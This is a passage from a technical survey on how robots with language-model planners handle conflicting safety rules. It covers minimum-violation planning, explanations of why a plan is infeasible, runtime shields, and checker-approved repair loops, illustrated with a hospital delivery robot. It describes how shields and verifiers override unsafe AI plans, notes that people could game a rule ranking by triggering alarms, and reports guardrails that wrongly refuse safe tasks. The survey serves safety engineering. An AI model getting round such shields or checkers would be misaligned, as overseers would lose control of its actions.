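The 2013 algorithm by Tůmová and colleagues, which RoboGuard simplifies to two specifications, chooses among any number of conflicting formulas. Its inputs are a map, a list of LTL formulas φ₁, …, φₙ and a reward for each formula. The reward of a plan is

Σ rew(φᵢ), summed over the formulas that the plan satisfies,

and the algorithm finds a plan with the highest reward. The plans are infinite, so they can include patrols.

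The obvious method is to try every subset of the formulas, which takes up to 2ⁿ searches, or 1,024 for ten formulas. Tůmová and colleagues instead build one weighted automaton that contains all the choices. They start with a Büchi automaton for each formula, which accepts an infinite word if it keeps returning to accepting states forever. Some formulas have several sets of accepting states, and the automaton must keep returning to each set. The combined automaton runs all n automata in parallel and adds a pointer, which starts at 0:

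1. From 0, the pointer can stay where it is for no reward, or move to any formula φⱼ and collect rew(φⱼ).
2. At φⱼ, it must wait until that formula's automaton has visited each of its accepting sets.
3. It can then move to a later formula and collect that reward, or return to 0.

The combined automaton accepts a word if the pointer keeps returning to 0. Each tour from 0 back to 0 collects the rewards of the formulas where the pointer stopped, and a robot that repeats the same tour forever satisfies all of those formulas. The pointer can skip any formula, losing its reward, so one automaton covers every subset of the formulas.

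The program combines this automaton with the map and looks for a path that leads into the best repeating cycle. An outer search finds the reachable states in which the pointer is at 0. From each one, an inner search finds the highest reward a tour can collect, which takes one pass because the pointer only moves to later formulas. The program then tries the tours in descending order of reward and keeps the first one from which the robot can return to its starting state. Only one tour in the cycle needs to collect rewards, because the robot can make the rest of the trip with the pointer at 0. The outer search starts the inner searches in an order that lets each one skip every state an earlier one visited.

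If the product has size N, the search takes time of order N log N, where the logarithm comes from sorting the tours. N can still grow exponentially with the total number of operators in the formulas. The saving over 2ⁿ separate searches also depends on the kind of formula. It is greatest for goals such as "eventually visit x" or "keep visiting x", whose automata can read any word without getting stuck. The automaton for a prohibition gets stuck at the first violation, so the program has to add a state that lets it continue reading. With n prohibitions, the combined automaton may therefore need 2ⁿ states, one for each subset the robot could have broken, so a hospital with a long list of prohibitions would gain little.

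Several small rewards can normally outweigh a large one. To prevent this, a designer can set the reward of φᵢ to 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The rewards of all later formulas then add up to 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1, which is 1 less than the reward of φᵢ. This creates a lexicographic order, in which satisfying lower-priority formulas cannot make up for violating a higher-priority one.

In the fire alarm example, suppose the hospital ranks the alarm rule first, the isolation rule second and the drop-off rule third, so that their rewards are 4, 2 and 1.

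| Response | Alarm rule | Isolation rule | Drop-off rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the pharmacy | broken | kept | kept | 3 |
| Wait in the isolation room | kept | broken | kept | 5 |
| Drive through to the ward | kept | broken | broken | 4 |

The robot waits in the isolation room.

### The rescue mission's total

Tůmová and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a military rescue. Enemy targets guard three captured units, F1, F2 and F3. Two drones can destroy the targets, though they can destroy some of them only by sacrificing themselves, and a ground vehicle then collects the units. There are eight formulas:

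| Requirement | Number of formulas | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a captured unit to base | 3 | 10 |
| Do not collect F3 before F1, or before F2 | 2 | 10 |
| Do not lose a vehicle, and bring it to base | 3 | 1 |

No strategy can rescue both F1 and F2, and rescuing either one means losing at least one drone. In the program's solution, one drone is sacrificed, the ground vehicle collects F1 and then F3, and the two surviving vehicles return to base.

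The paper gives the reward as 32, "as expected", but the table gives 42: 20 for the two rescues, 20 for the two ordering rules and 2 for the two surviving vehicles. Both ordering rules hold because the vehicle collects F1 before F3 and never collects F2. The total would be 32 if the two ordering rules counted as one, or if the vehicle drove through F1's location again after collecting F3, which would break one of those rules as written. The strategy is still optimal, because no other can earn more than 42.

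The printed formula for keeping a vehicle also seems to contain a stray negation. It requires that the proposition "the vehicle is active" never be true, so no vehicle that takes part in the mission could earn the reward.

A team that never leaves base would earn 23 of the 42 points, because it loses no vehicles and can't collect F3 too early. A robot can earn points for obeying prohibitions without doing anything, so a designer who mixes prohibitions with goals should check how many points an idle robot would get.

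### Breaking a rule as briefly as possible

With these rewards, a car that strays into the wrong lane for a second loses as much as one that drives there for a kilometre. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) therefore takes duration into account. Its algorithm finds a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea to a car that moves continuously and can't turn on the spot.

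The minimum-violation measure scores each rule by multiplying the duration of each deleted part of the journey by the rule's weight and adding the results. The program then adds the scores of rules of equal rank, which gives a list with one total per rank, such as (0, 1, 25). It compares journeys by these totals, starting with the highest rank, and uses travel time only to break ties.

In simulation, Reyes Castro and colleagues gave top priority to staying off the sidewalk and second priority to not crossing a solid centre line. Driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line shared third place. With no rules, the car took a shortcut along the sidewalk. With the sidewalk and direction rules, it passed an obstacle, returned to its lane, then pulled out again for the next one. When the team added the dotted-line rule, the car stayed out of its lane until it had passed both obstacles.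 The team also ran the program on a golf cart in Singapore, and the cart overtook a stalled car at about 10 km/h.

The program builds routes from random samples, and the routes approach the best one only as the number of samples grows. In one scene, an early route crossed a solid line twice and a later one only once. A car that has to act early may therefore break more rules than necessary.

Duration isn't the right measure for every rule, and the program charges for each line crossing once, however long it lasts. The fire alarm example shows why this matters. Suppose the alarm lasts 10 time units and the robot covers one unit of length per time unit. The scores for the alarm, isolation and drop-off rules, in that order, are then:

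- stay in the pharmacy: (9, 0, 0);
- wait in the isolation room: (0, 9, 0);
- drive through to the ward: (0, 1, 8).

The robot now drives through to the ward because this shortens its time in the isolation room from 9 units to 1, but it may carry an infection to the patients. If the isolation rule counts entries instead of time, waiting scores (0, 1, 0) and the robot stays in the isolation room, as it did with the rewards.

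Both driving papers also assume that the car must reach its destination, even if it has to break rules to get there. In the hospital, this assumption would be as dangerous as the finite penalty M, because the robot would again go through the isolation room when the scan corridor is closed. The hospital can prevent this by ranking the request below every safety rule, or by searching for the least bad violation only when no safe plan exists even if the robot drops the request.

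### Ranking rules for continuous motion

Many driving rules concern quantities such as speed or the distance to the next car, which signal temporal logic (STL) is designed to handle. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the lane edge is at least 0". Each formula gets a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the motion satisfies the formula with some margin and negative if the motion breaks it.

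The standard robustness of an "always" formula is its value at the worst moment. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that this measure can't separate two cars that both stray 1 metre out of their lane, even if only one of them returns. Their own measure adds the time. For a violation under way at step k, the score is the largest value of

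w × τ/K + (size of the violation at step k + τ),

where τ runs over the further steps for which the violation lasts, K is the length of the planning period in steps, and w sets how much time matters. In their driving tests w and K are both 15, so each further step adds 1. A car that is 1 metre outside its lane for 5 steps scores 5, and a car that is outside for 12 steps scores 12.

Comparing such scores lexicographically would give absurd results, because a plan with scores (3.005, 100) would beat one with (3.006, 2). The planner therefore assigns each rule's score to a numbered interval, with 0 for no violation. It then joins the interval numbers in binary, with the most important rule first, to form a single number. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. The rules, in order of importance, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane.

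| Motion | Intervals | Binary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Stay in the lane, with little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collide | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The powers of two preserve the ranking as they did in the rewards 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, but a car can now break a rule to several degrees. Because everything is combined into one number, the planner needs only one optimization. It generates random sequences of steering and acceleration, shifts towards those with the lowest numbers, and repeats this 20 times.

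The intervals can also rank motions in the wrong order. If two motions fall into the same interval for an important rule, a lesser rule decides between them, and the motion that breaks the important rule slightly more can rank higher. Finer intervals make this less harmful. In the driving tests, the collision rule puts all violations in one interval, so if the planner finds no way to avoid a collision, a scrape and a head-on crash count the same under that rule.

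Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules. The car's physical limits ranked first, then avoiding collisions, then making way for ambulances, with keeping to the schedule last. At a simulated junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when another driver cut in.

Over 1,750 simulated scenarios, the new planner took an average of 0.38 seconds. The usual method, which optimizes one rule at a time and doesn't let later rules worsen the results for earlier ones, took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenarios. This comparison probably overstates the new planner's advantage, because the usual method ran on the same random sampler and had to discard every sample that fell short of an earlier optimum. When it found a solution, the quality was almost identical to the new planner's. The new planner is still too slow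 to replan at every step, since its average planning time exceeds the 0.2-second step even on a powerful workstation.

### Approving a deliberate violation

In Halder and colleagues' design, an ordinary planner first looks for a motion that satisfies every rule, and a repair program may then try to fix the result. The minimum-violation planner proposes a motion only if both fail. A safety operator or an automated verifier should approve that motion because it breaks rules by design. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids collisions. Halder and colleagues don't build or test the approval step.

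That step needs its own criteria, since a verifier that applied the same 12 rules would reject every motion. It also has to be quick. A moving car needs an automated verifier because no operator can approve a swerve in a fraction of a second, whereas a hospital robot can usually stop and wait for a person. In the fire alarm example, the robot can't wait, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether an alarm can override the isolation rule. The hospital also has to choose the fail-safe action for each place, because a robot that stops could block an emergency exit.

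### Telling the user why

If the robot can't do what the nurse asked, the message "no plan found" doesn't help her decide what to do next. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) show how to find a minimal set of conflicting requirements, meaning that the robot can't satisfy all of them together but could satisfy the rest if any one were removed.

In one simple method, the program removes the safety rules one at a time and checks whether the robot could now reach the goal. If it still can't, the rule isn't needed to explain the failure, and the program discards it for good. If it can, the program puts the rule back. The rules that remain at the end form a minimal conflict with the goal.

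Suppose the hospital's scan corridor is closed and the nurse wants a delivery to the ward. The program first removes the isolation rule. The robot could now drive through the isolation room but still couldn't scan the item, so the delivery remains impossible and the program discards the rule. It then removes the drop-off rule, which makes the delivery possible, and puts that rule back. The nurse learns that the drop-off rule conflicts with her request while the corridor is closed.

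This is true but misleading. If she arranges for someone to scan the item by hand and the hospital waives the drop-off rule, the robot still can't deliver, because the isolation rule blocks the only other route. If the program had tried the rules in the opposite order, it would have reported the isolation rule instead. The request has two minimal conflicts, and the method finds only one. The system should therefore check that a remedy makes the delivery possible with all the other rules in force before suggesting it.

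The method also works for robots that must react to events. Raman and Kress-Gazit call a specification unsatisfiable if the robot would fail whatever its surroundings did, and unrealizable if its surroundings could make it fail by behaving in some permitted way. In one example, a robot must cross a building, keep its camera on and stay out of a certain room whenever it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can move around the first four rooms forever without reaching its goal. The explanation should include the rule about people and omit the one about the camera.

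A second method writes out the rules for a fixed number of steps and uses a logic solver to find which of them conflict. This is often faster, but the result depends on the number of steps. In the same building, with 8 steps or fewer, the solver identifies only the layout as the cause, because the robot couldn't reach the goal in that time even without the rule about people. The solver includes that rule in the conflict only with 9 steps or more.

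### When an assumption fails

Specifications for reactive robots usually have the form "if these assumptions about the surroundings hold, the robot will do the following". If an assumption turns out to be false, the guarantee no longer applies. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to restore the guarantee by giving the robot new skills, without changing the task or the safety rules.

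In their main example, a robot carries a cup between two tables in a factory. It takes the full cup one way and the empty cup the other, and an empty cup must never enter a certain area. The designers assumed that the cup could fill or empty only on a table. But the cup empties while the robot is carrying it towards the forbidden area, and none of the robot's skills lets it turn back halfway.

INPROVF prompts a language model for new skills, giving it an English description of the robot's surroundings, existing skills, task and failed assumption. A program checks the syntax of the answer, relaxes the failed assumption to allow for what happened, and tests whether a controller with the new skills can always complete the task within the safety rules. If the controller can't, the program works out how the surroundings could make the robot fail and sends the language model the safety rule a skill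 would break or the goal the robot could never reach. In the factory, a skill that takes the robot back the way it came solves the problem. The robot puts the cup down at the loading table and waits for someone to refill it.

Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on 12 failed assumptions, three times each, and it repaired 35 of the 36 cases within five rounds. Without feedback from the checker it repaired 26, and without the English descriptions it repaired 20. An earlier method that used only formal synthesis averaged 144 seconds in the small factory, compared with 92 for INPROVF, and didn't finish within 50 minutes in any of the three larger settings.

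The check guarantees that the new skills are sufficient in the abstract model of the factory, but not that the real robot can perform them. A repair takes a minute or more, so the system also needs a fail-safe action for the robot to take in the meantime.

### Should a safety rule ever yield?

Arguments for ranking safety rules come mainly from driving. A car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle can obey every rule by waiting, possibly for hours, but a human driver would cross the line once the road was clear. Designers could write exceptions into each rule, but Halder and colleagues argue that listing every combination of conflicts is cumbersome and often intractable. A ranking avoids the need for such a list and also covers combinations that nobody thought of.

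*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks "do not collide" above "do not cross the double line". It also ranks avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those that someone else causes. If a crash is unavoidable, a planner that simply forbids all collisions has no basis for choosing between them.

A designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two rules can be equally important or not comparable. The planner may then need someone to choose between plans, as with the nurse who can't rank plans B and C. A strict ranking avoids this, but the planner will then accept any violation of a lower-ranked rule, however large, to prevent a small violation of a higher-ranked one. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal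 Refinement* (2026) calls instead for explicit, adjustable trade-offs.

The main argument against ranking is that a robot will break a ranked rule whenever its planner finds no alternative, and the planner may be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports an obstacle on the way to the dock during an alarm, the robot might enter the isolation room even though it could have reached the dock. People could also exploit the ranking by closing a door or setting off an alarm to influence which rule the robot breaks.

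According to the 2019 rulebooks paper, a car with safety rules at the top of the ranking can adapt to local driving habits "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". The ranking does stop lower rules from overriding higher ones, but the car can still break even the highest rule when the planner finds no motion that satisfies it.

Several systems rank most rules but treat avoiding collisions as mandatory. Reyes Castro and colleagues write that avoiding obstacles "should be obeyed at all times", and their program discards any motion that passes through an obstacle before comparing the rest. Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, take a similar approach for robots whose dynamics are unknown. Their planner can skip parts of an impossible task for a penalty, but it only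 uses routes that avoid the known obstacles. Halder and colleagues instead include collisions in the ranking and rely on the fail-safe manoeuvre if nobody approves the result.

A hospital robot can have more unbreakable rules than a car, because it moves slowly and can nearly always stop. The isolation rule should probably be one of them, unless the hospital's infection specialists decide that a fire alarm takes priority. But someone still has to choose between unbreakable rules when they conflict. If the hospital makes both the isolation rule and the alarm rule unbreakable, the robot in the pharmacy will carry out its fail-safe action, and whoever chose that action has decided which rule the robot breaks.

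## Correcting actions while the robot is moving

A repair program checks a plan against the world model from before the robot set off. In that model, plan A, which reaches the ward by the scan corridor, is safe. But if people blocked the way into the corridor while the robot was collecting the nurse's item, a navigation program searching for a detour would take the robot through the isolation room.

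Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a mobile robot arm whose violations arose during execution, for example because a person came too close. Systems that checked only before execution missed all of these violations and continued unsafely every time, while a system with continuous monitoring continued unsafely 22.2% of the time. The first result follows from the test's design, since a check that has finished running can't detect later violations. One of the systems that checked only beforehand imitated RoboGuard, though the real RoboGuard rechecks plans as its map grows. More informatively, the monitor detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, because it ignored that signal except in settings marked as shared with people.

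A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action that would make a violation of the safety rules unavoidable. It is computed from those rules and a model of the robot's surroundings. Checking beforehand matters for a rule such as "never enter the isolation room", because by the time a violation is detected, the robot is already in the room.

### A game against the surroundings

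The designer of a shield needs to know what people, doors and alarms might do, but does not need to predict which of these things will happen. Synthesis programs therefore treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game. The robot chooses an action, the opponent chooses any change the model permits, and the robot loses if it ever breaks a safety rule. Tumova and colleagues explain that synthesis then means finding a winning strategy, one that works whatever the opponent does.

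The main task is to find the states from which the robot can stay safe forever. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, define them as the largest set S for which

S = Safe ∩ {s : some action a exists such that every state that can follow s and a is in S}.

Here Safe contains the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, and S can be much smaller. In the running example, a player keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it, but can hit it only at a height of at least 4 metres. Once the ball no longer bounces that high, the player can't keep it going, although it will bounce for a while longer.

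Suppose that people in the hospital can block or clear the way between the pharmacy and the scan corridor, and that a fire alarm can start or stop. As before, the robot must leave the pharmacy as soon as the alarm starts and stay out until it stops, but this time the alarm shuts only the door between the pharmacy and the dock. To keep the game small, we assume that every move takes one step, that the robot may wait, and that at most one thing in the surroundings changes after each step.

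The seven safe nodes of the product graph, combined with the two states of the alarm and the two of the corridor, give 28 states. The program then works as follows:

1. Start with all 28 states.
2. Remove any state in which every available action either breaks a rule or could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

The first pass removes two states. In both, the robot is in the pharmacy, the alarm is on and the way to the corridor is blocked. They differ only in whether the robot has already been to the scan corridor. The robot hasn't broken a rule yet, but it can't avoid breaking one, because waiting would break the alarm rule and the only open exit leads to the isolation room. The second pass removes nothing, so 26 states remain.

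The shield passes an action if it breaks no rule and every state that could follow is among the 26. For a robot in the pharmacy, this gives:

| Alarm | Way to the corridor | Actions the shield passes |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Open | Wait, go to the dock, go to the corridor |
| Off | Blocked | Go to the dock |
| On | Open | Go to the corridor |
| On | Blocked | None |

Suppose people block the way while the robot is in the pharmacy. If the language model proposes going to the isolation room or waiting for the way to clear, the shield sends the robot to the dock instead. Waiting breaks no rule, but the shield prevents it because if the alarm started next, the robot would be trapped and have to choose between the alarm rule and the isolation rule.

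This assumes that at most one thing changes at a time. If the alarm could start at the same moment as someone blocked the way, entering the pharmacy would always carry a risk of being trapped. The shield would then keep the robot at the dock forever, where it would be safe but unable to do its task. Specifications therefore often include such assumptions, as in GR(1), a class of formulas that Tumova and colleagues describe. A stronger assumption can make the shield less cautious, but it may turn out to be false during a mission.

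### When the map is incomplete

The computation above requires a list of everything that can change. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built shields for robots that discover obstacles as they go. Before the mission, their program computes a small shield for each obstacle that might turn up. During the mission, it combines the shields for the obstacles the robot has found, and the combined shield allows only the actions that all of them allow.

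This intersection can be empty. In the hospital, with the alarm on and the corridor blocked, a shield for the isolation rule alone would let the robot wait in the pharmacy, and a shield for the alarm rule alone would let it go to the isolation room. The two shields have no allowed action in common, so the program has to remove that state and check again for other states that depended on it, as in step 2 above.

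The shield treats any area the robot hasn't seen as unsafe. When the robot discovers something new, it keeps using the old shield until the new one covers its current position. In navigation tests, the shields kept the robot safe every time. Updating a shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch.

### Two meanings of minimal interference

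Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them for electronic circuits too complex to verify in full. The shield corrects a circuit's output "only if necessary, and as little as possible". This property, which the paper calls minimum interference, combines two requirements, and a shield can meet one without the other.

Corsi and colleagues define "only if necessary" to mean that a shield may change an action u proposed in state x only if some disturbance w would put the next state, f(x, u, w), outside the set of states that the shield can keep safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) meets this condition by passing every action guaranteed to keep the next state inside that set. Its shield can come before the agent and remove unsafe actions from the agent's options, or come after the agent and replace an unsafe choice.

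"As little as possible" concerns the choice of replacement action, which the definition by Corsi and colleagues does not specify. Suppose the alarm is off, the way to the corridor is open, and the language model proposes going from the pharmacy to the isolation room. The shield has to intervene, and it could make the robot wait, return to the dock or go to the scan corridor. All three are safe, and the intervention is necessary whichever one the shield chooses, but only going to the corridor brings the item closer to the ward.

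Bloem and colleagues measure the size of a correction by the distance between the circuit's outputs and the shield's. Their example is a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green lights together, and the green light may pass from one road to the other only after both have been red. If the farm road is green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green, the shield can either keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. These corrections allow different lights at the next step, so a wrong guess about the controller's intended output can force the shield to make more changes later. Their shield tracks both possibilities until the controller's later outputs rule one out.

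They also limit how long a correction can last. Once a violation becomes unavoidable without the shield, the shield may depart from the circuit's output for at most k consecutive steps. If the circuit makes a second error during this recovery, the shield keeps enforcing the safety rules but stops limiting its departures. For the traffic lights, k = 1 was enough.

### Making corrections smaller or cheaper

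Meng Wu and colleagues designed a shield that, at each step, chooses the safe output that changes the fewest signals. Pandya and Wakankar (2019) extended this in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* by minimizing the expected number of changes over the current step and the next H steps. With H = 0, their method gives the earlier shield.

In a test on a small requirement with random inputs, a shield not designed to minimize changes left the output unchanged in 25% of steps. Choosing the nearest output at each step raised this to 83.3%, and looking ten steps ahead raised it only slightly further, to 85.7%. Looking ahead might help more with a language model, whose errors are not random and may recur in the same situation.

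In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), the shield balances the system's performance against a penalty for interfering, for instance 1 for each action it changes. Such a shield may intervene even when safety doesn't require it. When traffic is unusually heavy in one direction, it may override a traffic light controller simply to reduce waiting times. In a hospital, the same method could take account of the nurse's penalties, so that going to the corridor would score better than waiting in the pharmacy.

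### A shield for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) puts a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates an instruction such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit code for the robot's gait, speed, direction and posture. The shield receives this code along with a second one that describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. Its specification includes rules that limit the speed to level 3 on slippery ground and forbid jumping when the battery is low. It also contains assumptions about the surroundings, such as a limit on how much the slope can change in one step.

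The team ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four simulated robots. The table gives the total number of safety violations.

| Source of the instructions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

The method guarantees the zeros as long as the simulator matches the shield's model, so they provide little evidence about a real robot on real ground. They do show that the software enforced its rules as designed. The shield was also fast, taking about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

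In another test, the robot received odd instructions such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo." Over 160 scenarios, it made 123 unsafe moves without the shield and none with it. With the shield, its average speed fell about 35%, from 10.95 to 7.08. The corrections alone may not explain the drop. Rodríguez and Sánchez report that the shield intervened at a rate of about 7%. If that is the share of steps, and speed is on the code's scale of 0 to 15, cutting the speed from 15 to 0 at each intervention would lower the average by only about 1. They didn't measure how well the robot completed tasks, so it is unclear how much the slowdown would matter to a user.

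Some of the slowdown could come from the choice of replacement. SafeTap gets each replacement from a Skolem function, which takes the current situation and returns some value that satisfies the rules. If the model proposes speed 5 on slippery ground, speeds 3 and 0 both satisfy the speed rule, and the function may return either. Rodríguez and Sánchez aim to preserve the model's intent, but they don't show that the replacement is the nearest safe action.

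Explaining the corrections to the planner also helped. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, a second language model described each correction and the reason for it. Repeated unsafe proposals fell from an average of 42 to 17 per robot type, a 59% reduction. There is still reason to keep the shield running after the planner has learned from its mistakes, because it repeats some unsafe proposals and may try another unsafe route when one is blocked.

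### Inserting forgotten actions

Replacing one action with another isn't always enough, because some hazards arise when the robot leaves out an action. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that can insert missing actions into a household robot's plan. Before each action, the guardrail runs two checks using a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

The forward check determines whether the next action is dangerous in the current scene. Turning on a microwave is fine if it contains food but not if it contains a fork. The model retrieves similar cases from memory and writes a short logical test, which a program then runs on a description of the scene. If the test detects a hazard, the guardrail blocks the action.

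The backward check compares the robot's recent actions with a list of requirements that the model derives from the task at the start. There are three types:

- a prerequisite must come before a risky action, such as taking the fork out before turning on the microwave;
- an obligation must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on;
- an adjacent action must follow immediately.

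If the robot violates a requirement, the guardrail inserts the missing action and then returns the robot to its original plan. The step limit makes an obligation a safety rule by giving it a definite deadline.

The RoboSafe paper compares several guardrails on three agents built on GPT-4o in a simulated home. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge whether each action is harmful, while AgentSpec applies rules written by people. The table gives averages over the three agents.

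| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Long tasks completed safely | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 8.0% | 96.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 4.0% | 24.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 6.0% | 91.2% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 32.0% | 89.0% |

The long tasks are the most relevant to plan repair because each has a legitimate goal and a hazard that the agent must deal with on the way. A guardrail that can only block actions helps little here, and ThinkSafe halved the already low completion rate. RoboSafe quadrupled it, but about two thirds of the tasks still failed.

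RoboSafe doesn't compute the states from which a requirement can still be met, so its corrections may come too late. Suppose the robot must turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on, but it uses the first step to move away. It needs a second step to return and a third to turn the stove off, which exceeds the limit. A shield computed from a map of the kitchen would have blocked the step away. RoboSafe's requirements list only the trigger, the response and the number of steps allowed, so they don't account for the walk back to the stove. The model may also fail to generate a requirement. But nobody has to write a formula for every appliance, which is a considerable advantage in a home.

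### How a small correction can cost more later

Even a shield that always chooses the nearest safe action can produce a poor plan. For example, suppose the robot is in the pharmacy again, with the alarm off and the way to the corridor open. The language model proposes the isolation room, and the shield compares replacements by their distance on the map from that room. The robot waits, because waiting leaves it 1 away, while the dock and the corridor are both 3 away.

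If the model proposes the isolation room again, the robot waits again. After four such proposals, the corrections add up to 4 and the nurse still has no delivery. Going to the corridor would have required a single correction of 3. From there the robot can safely reach the ward, the next place in the model's plan, so the shield would have had nothing more to correct.

Brorholt and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared ways of choosing the replacement action. Choosing it to limit interventions raised the task's cost by 3.7% compared with a shield tuned for neither purpose, while choosing it to limit the task's cost raised the number of interventions by 29.1%. They also found that agents performed better when they trained with the shield than when it was added afterwards, because they could then plan around it.

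If a robot has a language model planner, it is sensible to let the shield choose the immediate action and then rerun the whole-plan search from wherever the robot ends up. When people block the way to the corridor, the shield immediately sends the robot from the pharmacy back to the dock, because the alarm could start at any moment. The search can then compare delivering to the ward once the way clears, which will take another 7 units of travel, with skipping the delivery, which has a penalty of 12. The robot should therefore wait at the dock, and its total journey will be 11 units instead of 7.

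The search should consider only actions that the shield would allow. Otherwise it might return a plan in which the robot waits in the pharmacy, and the shield would interrupt that plan as soon as the robot tried to follow it. The hospital also has to decide how long the robot should wait before giving up on the ward, because the penalties and route lengths don't include the nurse's time.

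## Letting a language model rewrite the plan and a checker approve it

Before a program can search the product graph, someone has to write down the map, the rules and the penalties. Many systems for language model planners skip the search. A checker tests the proposed plan and reports the broken rule and the steps that led to the violation, and the language model writes a new plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes this loop in general terms. If the checkers are sound, any plan they approve is sound too, but the loop only produces a plan if the language model proposes one that passes.

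### One round on the hospital plan

In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026), when the checker finds a plan unsafe, GPT-5 receives the plan, the violated rule, a trace of the events leading to the violation, and the available functions, robots and locations. It must answer in a fixed format and explain its repair.

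For the hospital robot, the message would contain:

- the plan: goto(pharmacy), goto(isolation), goto(ward);
- the broken rules: never enter the isolation room, and make no drop-off before the scan corridor;
- the trace: the robot breaks the isolation rule at step 2 and the drop-off rule at step 3;
- the six places and the routes between them.

Suppose the model deletes the isolation room and proposes goto(pharmacy), goto(ward). The checker rejects this too, because the robot would still deliver an unscanned item. On the next attempt, the model might propose plan A, which goes via the scan corridor to the ward, or plan B, which ends at the nurses' station. Both obey the safety rules, and the loop stops at the first plan that passes, so where the item goes depends on which plan the model proposes first.

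The checker could also test the request, F (pharmacy ∧ F ward), and would then reject plan B. But if the route from the corridor to the ward closed, this test would reject every safe plan, even though the nurse accepts the station in place of the ward for a penalty of 3. A checker with the edit system could instead calculate each plan's penalty, but determining whether a better plan existed would still require the search that the loop was meant to avoid.

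### How much to tell the model

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* compares two versions of a household planner. When a plan fails, one receives only the verdict, while the other also receives the reason, for example that the pot is metal and the microwave is on. Neither version carried out a hazardous action. Adding the reasons raised task completion from 63.4% to 77.3% and reduced wrongful refusals of safe tasks from 33.0% to 20.2%. The checker used manually verified scene descriptions, whereas the paper's own vision system described scenes with 76.3% accuracy.

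Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, found a similar benefit for teams of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms. Their diagnostics list the violated constraint, the tasks then under way, and any machine that two parallel tasks both need. They ran 28 simulated missions five times each. GPT-5 succeeded in 87.9% of runs with these diagnostics, in 63.6% with only a notice that an error had occurred, and in 54.3% with no replanning after a failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained less from the detailed diagnostics, rising from 65.0% to 76.4%.

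Lim and colleagues tested their loop on three assembly jobs, with 20 trials of each and at most five repair attempts per trial. The baseline was GPT-5 with the safety rules in its prompt and no checker.

| Robots | Safety rules | Rules kept, no checker | Rules kept, with the loop | Average repair attempts | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1.5 s |
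| 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 25.5 s |

These percentages are the share of rule checks that passed, so they don't show how many plans were safe. In the smallest job, 92.5% means that 3 of 40 rule checks failed, so at least two of the 20 trials ended with an unsafe plan. The checker should have rejected those plans, and a factory that ran only approved plans would have had unfinished work rather than accidents. Checking time grew because robots can carry out independent tasks in many orders, and the checker explores all of them. It visited 170 states in the smallest job and 14,618 in the largest.

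### Five repair loops compared

| System | What the checker reports | What stays of the old plan | What approval means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Broken rule and event trace | Whatever GPT-5 keeps | No possible order of the tasks breaks a rule |
| *GAVEL* | Failed action, unmet goals, unsafe end state | Steps that need no correction, unless the language model replans | The simulated plan runs, reaches the goal, and closes or switches off what it should |
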